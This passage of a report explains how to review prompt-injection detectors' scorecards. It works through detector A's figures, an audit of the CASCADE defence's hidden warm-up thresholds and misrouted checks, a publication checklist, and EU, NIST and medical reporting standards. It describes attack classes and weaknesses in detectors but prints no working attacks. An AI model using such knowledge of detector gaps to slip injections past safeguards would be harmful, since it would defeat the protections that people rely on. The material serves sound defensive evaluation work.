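Detector A's developer has a good answer to the last question. Its answer to the second is poor because it used the same program to encode its training examples and its test attacks. It has no evidence on adaptive attacks and should say so. An argument that the detector ought to resist them would not replace a test.

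The reviewer can also write a few new attacks against the company's agent and keep them private. ISED recommends holding back part of any test set because developers may train on whatever is public, but adds that the held-back part must be large to reduce this risk much. If the detector runs on the vendor's servers, testing it sends the vendor the attacks. They are then no longer private, so the reviewer should write new ones for the next round.

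### Checks that take an hour

For these checks, the reviewer needs the page and the file of test records, which has one row per input.

The quickest check for a reviewer is to recompute the rates. For direct injection, 900 blocked and 70 held make 970 of 1,000, or 97%. Some errors are visible even without the results file. With 50 examples, recall can only be a multiple of 2%, so a reported 93% must be a mistake or come from a different number of examples.

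The reviewer should also check that the headline and the column titles match the figures under them. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş surveyed six other defences for the Model Context Protocol and found problems of both kinds. One paper's abstract claimed to reduce successful attacks by up to 94%, while its table gave average reductions of 37.2%, 47.5% and 51.3% for the three measures it tested. An early version of another paper listed 91.3%, 97.3% and 95.0% as false-positive rates, but these were the shares of harmless requests that the defence did not block. A later version corrected the error. Readers could have spotted it because a 97% false-positive rate would mean that the defence blocked almost every harmless request.

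A related check is to calculate the score of a detector that flags everything. On the test that Goehausen and Sousa built for their own detector, flagging everything would give an F1 of 84.44%, because most of the examples are attacks. On detector A's test, it would give 37.5%. An F1 of 85% would therefore be a poor result on the first test and a fairly good one on the second.

Next, the reviewer adds up the denominators. The attack classes should total 1,500, the benign classes 5,000 and the file 6,500 rows. If the developer had quietly left out the 20 injections that timed out, recall on indirect injection would rise to 83%, but the attack classes would total 1,480. If the file has more rows than the page accounts for, the developer should explain the extra rows.

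Reading examples takes longer. The reviewer, not the developer, should pick them at random, perhaps 20 of the 120 misses and 20 of the 100 false alarms. If one miss in ten has the same defect, such as a wrong label, a sample of 20 misses has about a 90% chance of including at least one. The sample should also include a few inputs that the detector seemingly got right.

If the file has scores, the reviewer can sort by score and see what happens when the threshold moves. On this page the two outcome columns already show one such move. Suppose the company decided that it could not staff a review queue and would rely on blocking alone:

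| Attack class | Recall, blocked or held | Recall, blocked only |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 97% | 90% |
| Data exfiltration | 96% | 84% |
| Indirect injection | 75% | 42.5% |
| Encoded text | 40% | 10% |
| *Pooled average* | *92%* | *80%* |
| *Class average* | *77%* | *57%* |

The pooled average falls by 12 points and the class average by 20. Recall drops most in the two classes that were already weak, by 32.5 points for indirect injection and 30 for encoded text. A reviewer who saw only the pooled figures would underestimate how much closing the queue reduces recall in those classes.

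The last check is to ask for the class list, floors and thresholds as they stood before the test. A dated email is usually enough. If the developer does not want to reveal them early, it can send a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if the file is edited. After the test, the developer hands over the file and the reviewer recomputes the code to check that it matches. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a hash to identify the exact test set behind their results. They had no such record of how they chose CASCADE's thresholds, and the surviving notes are consistent only on the point that no data from outside the test set was used.

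### Why records persuade more than descriptions

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş had written CASCADE's documentation and published two versions of their evaluation before they audited the system. The stored verdicts showed that these descriptions were wrong in several places.

One error concerned the rules that CASCADE applies before its other checks. The researchers tested a rule engine alone, then the whole system, and attributed the difference to the later stages. But the script loaded the rules from a different file for each test. The engine tested alone flagged 2,216 of the 5,000 requests, and the one inside CASCADE flagged 3,707.

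| | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|
| Rule engine tested alone | 61.1% | 6.0% |
| Rule engine inside CASCADE | 83.5% | 52.7% |
| CASCADE without the added model | 94.8% | 11.7% |

The second row shows that the later stages mainly correct for an overly sensitive set of rules, removing most of its false alarms and adding about 11 points of recall. With only the first and third rows, a reader would conclude that the later stages find many more attacks but nearly double the false alarms. A buyer deciding which stages to pay for would therefore need the second row, which the earlier evaluations did not include.

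Another error concerned blocking. According to the documentation, CASCADE blocks a request whenever its score reaches a fixed threshold. In the run without the added model, CASCADE blocked 24 requests, all among the first 48, and none of the remaining 4,952. The code uses different thresholds during a warm-up period, which lasts 50 requests by default. The test set happened to contain many identical texts, and without them the researchers could not have confirmed that a request's position mattered. CASCADE blocked twelve attacks early in the run but sent them to human review when the same texts came up again.

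All 27 later blocks came from a component meant to check tool outputs. CASCADE instead gave it the first 100 characters of each input, and it reacted to words such as "password". The harmless requests it blocked included a question about resetting a forgotten password.

Even the threshold for sending a request to review was uncertain. The code contained four candidate values (0.36, 0.37, 0.42 and 0.49), and the installation files set 0.42. The researchers inferred from the records that the real value was 0.36, because CASCADE moves some scores to exactly 0.05 or 0.02 below the threshold, and the stored scores clustered at 0.31 and 0.34. But CASCADE makes its decisions on a combined score that it did not store, so nobody can use the records to check how a different threshold would have changed those decisions.

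The first published version of the evaluation presented results from the rule engine alone as those of the complete system, and ranked CASCADE against other defences. The second version corrected the results and withdrew the ranking, but still treated the two rule engines as one. It also reported that the output checker had blocked nothing, and that overlap between the test set and CASCADE's stored examples had not inflated the results. The audit corrected all three statements.

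I would count the two faulty versions more in the team's favour than against it, though a reviewer might see them as a reason for distrust. The errors came to light only when the researchers compared the records with their description, and they published what they found. A vendor that supplies only a description could have made the same mistakes, and its customers would have no way to find out. One system can't show how common such errors are, but the people who made these knew the code and had no evident wish to mislead.

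The reviewer can check only what is recorded, so each row for detector A should give the input's class, label and original request, the exact text the detector received, the score that decided the outcome, the thresholds in use, the outcome, the delay and the software version. The reviewer can then send a few dozen of the inputs to the live product, in a different order, and compare the scores with those on file. This would catch a wrong version and could reveal a warm-up period like CASCADE's. The file includes working attacks, so it should go to the reviewer in confidence.

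#### The audit's ten items

Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş turned their findings into a checklist for detectors with several stages. In their view, a normal evaluation already produces everything needed to complete it. Here it is in plainer words, with detector A's position on each item:

| What to publish | Detector A |
|---|---|
| 1. The rule for counting an outcome as "flagged", and how many inputs got each outcome | On the page |
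| 2. The share of traffic sent to people, and the share of blocks that are correct | On the page |
| 3. The origin of the test examples, the proportion that are copies, and results for each origin | Partly: the page has origins but no separate results |
| 4. The score of a simple rule that looks only at clues left by the way the test was made | Missing: flagging all encoded text would catch all 50 attacks with no false alarms |
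| 5. A link from every altered copy to its original, with results for both | Partly: the file has the links, but nobody tested the ten requests unencoded |
| 6. Duplicates and training overlap, with results recalculated without them | Missing for the public collections |
| 7. Evidence from the records that the versions compared share the parts they are supposed to share, and that each part received the right input | Partly: the file has the inputs, and the page compares no versions |
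| 8. Whether earlier inputs can change later verdicts, including any warm-up, and what happens when an input is repeated | Not checked |
| 9. The deciding score and the thresholds in force for every input | In the file |
| 10. How the team chose the threshold, and on what data | On the page |

Item 2 needs care because 1,200 of detector A's 1,205 blocks were correct in the test, but only about 3% of its blocks would be correct on the agent's traffic.

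The checklist is a good guide to the errors its writers found in their own work. It has no item for label checks, intervals or adaptive attacks, so a detector could satisfy all ten items and still have a misleading scorecard.

### Results that carry their own conditions

Figures often lose their conditions when someone copies them into a slide or a comparison table. One remedy is to store the conditions in the same record as the figure. The software company Mozilla.ai does this for a library that gives developers access to many guardrails. According to its *Benchmarks & Model Cards*, each score is stored with the dataset revision, the rule for turning labels into "attack" or "harmless", the metric, the policy for setting the threshold, and the test software.

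The library treats two scores as comparable, and ranks them in the same column, only if all five match. An F1 at the best possible threshold therefore can't be ranked against an F1 at a fixed threshold of 0.5. A missing score appears as a dash, not as zero. Each record gives the source of the figure, and a contamination flag marks scores on data that the detector was trained on. The example record lists an F1 of 0.91 for a detector from the company deepset on deepset's own collection of injections, with the contamination flag set.

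Detector A's result on encoded text could travel in a similar record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Detector | A, version 2.3 |
| Dataset and revision | Encoded attacks, revision 1, March 2026 |
| Label mapping | Blocked or held counts as flagged |
| Metric and value | Recall, 20 of 50 (10 independent requests) |
| Threshold policy | Frozen at 0.50 before the test |
| Test software | Developer's own, version 1.4 |
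| Contamination | No exact copies; same encoding program |

The counts and the detector's version are additions to Mozilla.ai's example record. The last entry shows the limit of a yes-or-no contamination flag. Detector A did not train on these attacks, so "no" would be defensible, but it did train on output from the same program, which a buyer ought to know.

Requiring an exact match means that most scores published by separate evaluators will not be comparable, because they will seldom have used the same software and dataset revision. That is inconvenient for anyone who wants a ranking, but it usually reflects the evidence accurately. A buyer who needs a comparison can rerun the shortlisted detectors under one set of conditions.

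### What outside rules ask for

#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to declare the systems' "levels of accuracy and the relevant accuracy metrics" in the instructions for use, according to the European Commission's *Article 15*. The Commission's *Article 13* requires these instructions to be "concise, complete, correct and clear". The Act's preamble also urges providers to avoid misleading statements, according to *Recital 74* from the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

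These duties have not started yet. The European Parliament and Council amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July 2026 and gives companies more time, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the declaration duty now begins on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for the regulated products in Annex I, such as medical devices.

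Most prompt-injection detectors are unlikely to count as high-risk on their own. The duty can still matter to their developers, because a high-risk system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs. A company whose hiring software relies on detector A to stop injections in CVs will want per-class results to support its own claims.

Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy and names no metric. A developer might try to declare only Detector A's 96.6% accuracy, since that gives both a level and a metric, but it would be hard to call this complete. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* says that accuracy may not be the only suitable measure for a classifier, and refers readers to ISO/IEC TS 4213, a technical specification on classification metrics. It adds that a high-risk system's technical documentation must describe the metrics used.

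The EU's code of practice for large general-purpose models sets a separate standard for the companies that build them. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes that evaluations under the code must demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. For a scorecard, this means that the results must not come from a flaw in the test, that they must hold outside the test, and that other people must be able to reproduce them.

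#### Guidance on benchmark evaluations

In the United States the guidance is voluntary. NIST released a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March, according to its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In early December, the news list for NIST's AI centre showed no final version. The draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. In the draft, NIST also asks evaluators to qualify their claims and not to extend a result beyond the benchmark's purpose, according to Smith (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*.

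NIST's draft focuses on what models can do. A comment from Princeton University quotes the draft's statement that many of its practices also apply to properties such as robustness, and urges NIST to widen the scope. The International Network's guide for outside evaluators covers neither tests of safeguards nor the interpretation of results. So a developer can't show that a detector's scorecard is sound just by following either document.

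Much of the advice still applies. The Network asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring and what they are leaving out, to record each change to a test and its effect on the results, and to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a representative sample. It also warns that automation can push evaluators toward testing whatever is easy to score automatically. For detectors, that could mean testing thousands of injections made from templates and no attacks by a skilled person.

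A second NIST draft, on public documentation for AI, offers templates for describing datasets and models, and was open for comment until 16 September 2026, according to CADE's *NIST seeks public feedback on draft guidance for AI documentation*. Under the draft, adoption is voluntary, but a developer that claims to conform must meet every requirement marked "shall". A reviewer can therefore check such a claim against each requirement, which is not possible with a general promise to follow best practice.

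#### Medicine's reporting standard

Medical researchers have the closest equivalent to a scorecard standard. Researchers who follow STARD, a checklist for studies of diagnostic tests, report a table of test results against the true condition, with intervals for the error rates. They also report whether they fixed the cut-off beforehand or explored several, and who paid for the study. STARD-AI, an extension published in 2025, adds items on the datasets, the AI system under test, and bias between groups of patients.

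Nearly all of the medical checklist applies directly to security detectors. The diagnostic test corresponds to the detector, the true condition to the label, the cut-off to the threshold, and groups of patients to attack and benign classes. Unlike diseases, attackers can study a detector in order to evade it, so a developer who borrows the checklist should add a row for adaptive attacks.

No law requires detector developers to follow STARD-AI. The radiology studies mostly omitted the STARD items on unclear results, which suggests that a checklist achieves little unless someone enforces it. A medical journal can refuse a paper that omits required items. A company buying a detector has similar power if it refuses to buy without the scorecard page, the test records and a rerun on its own inputs.
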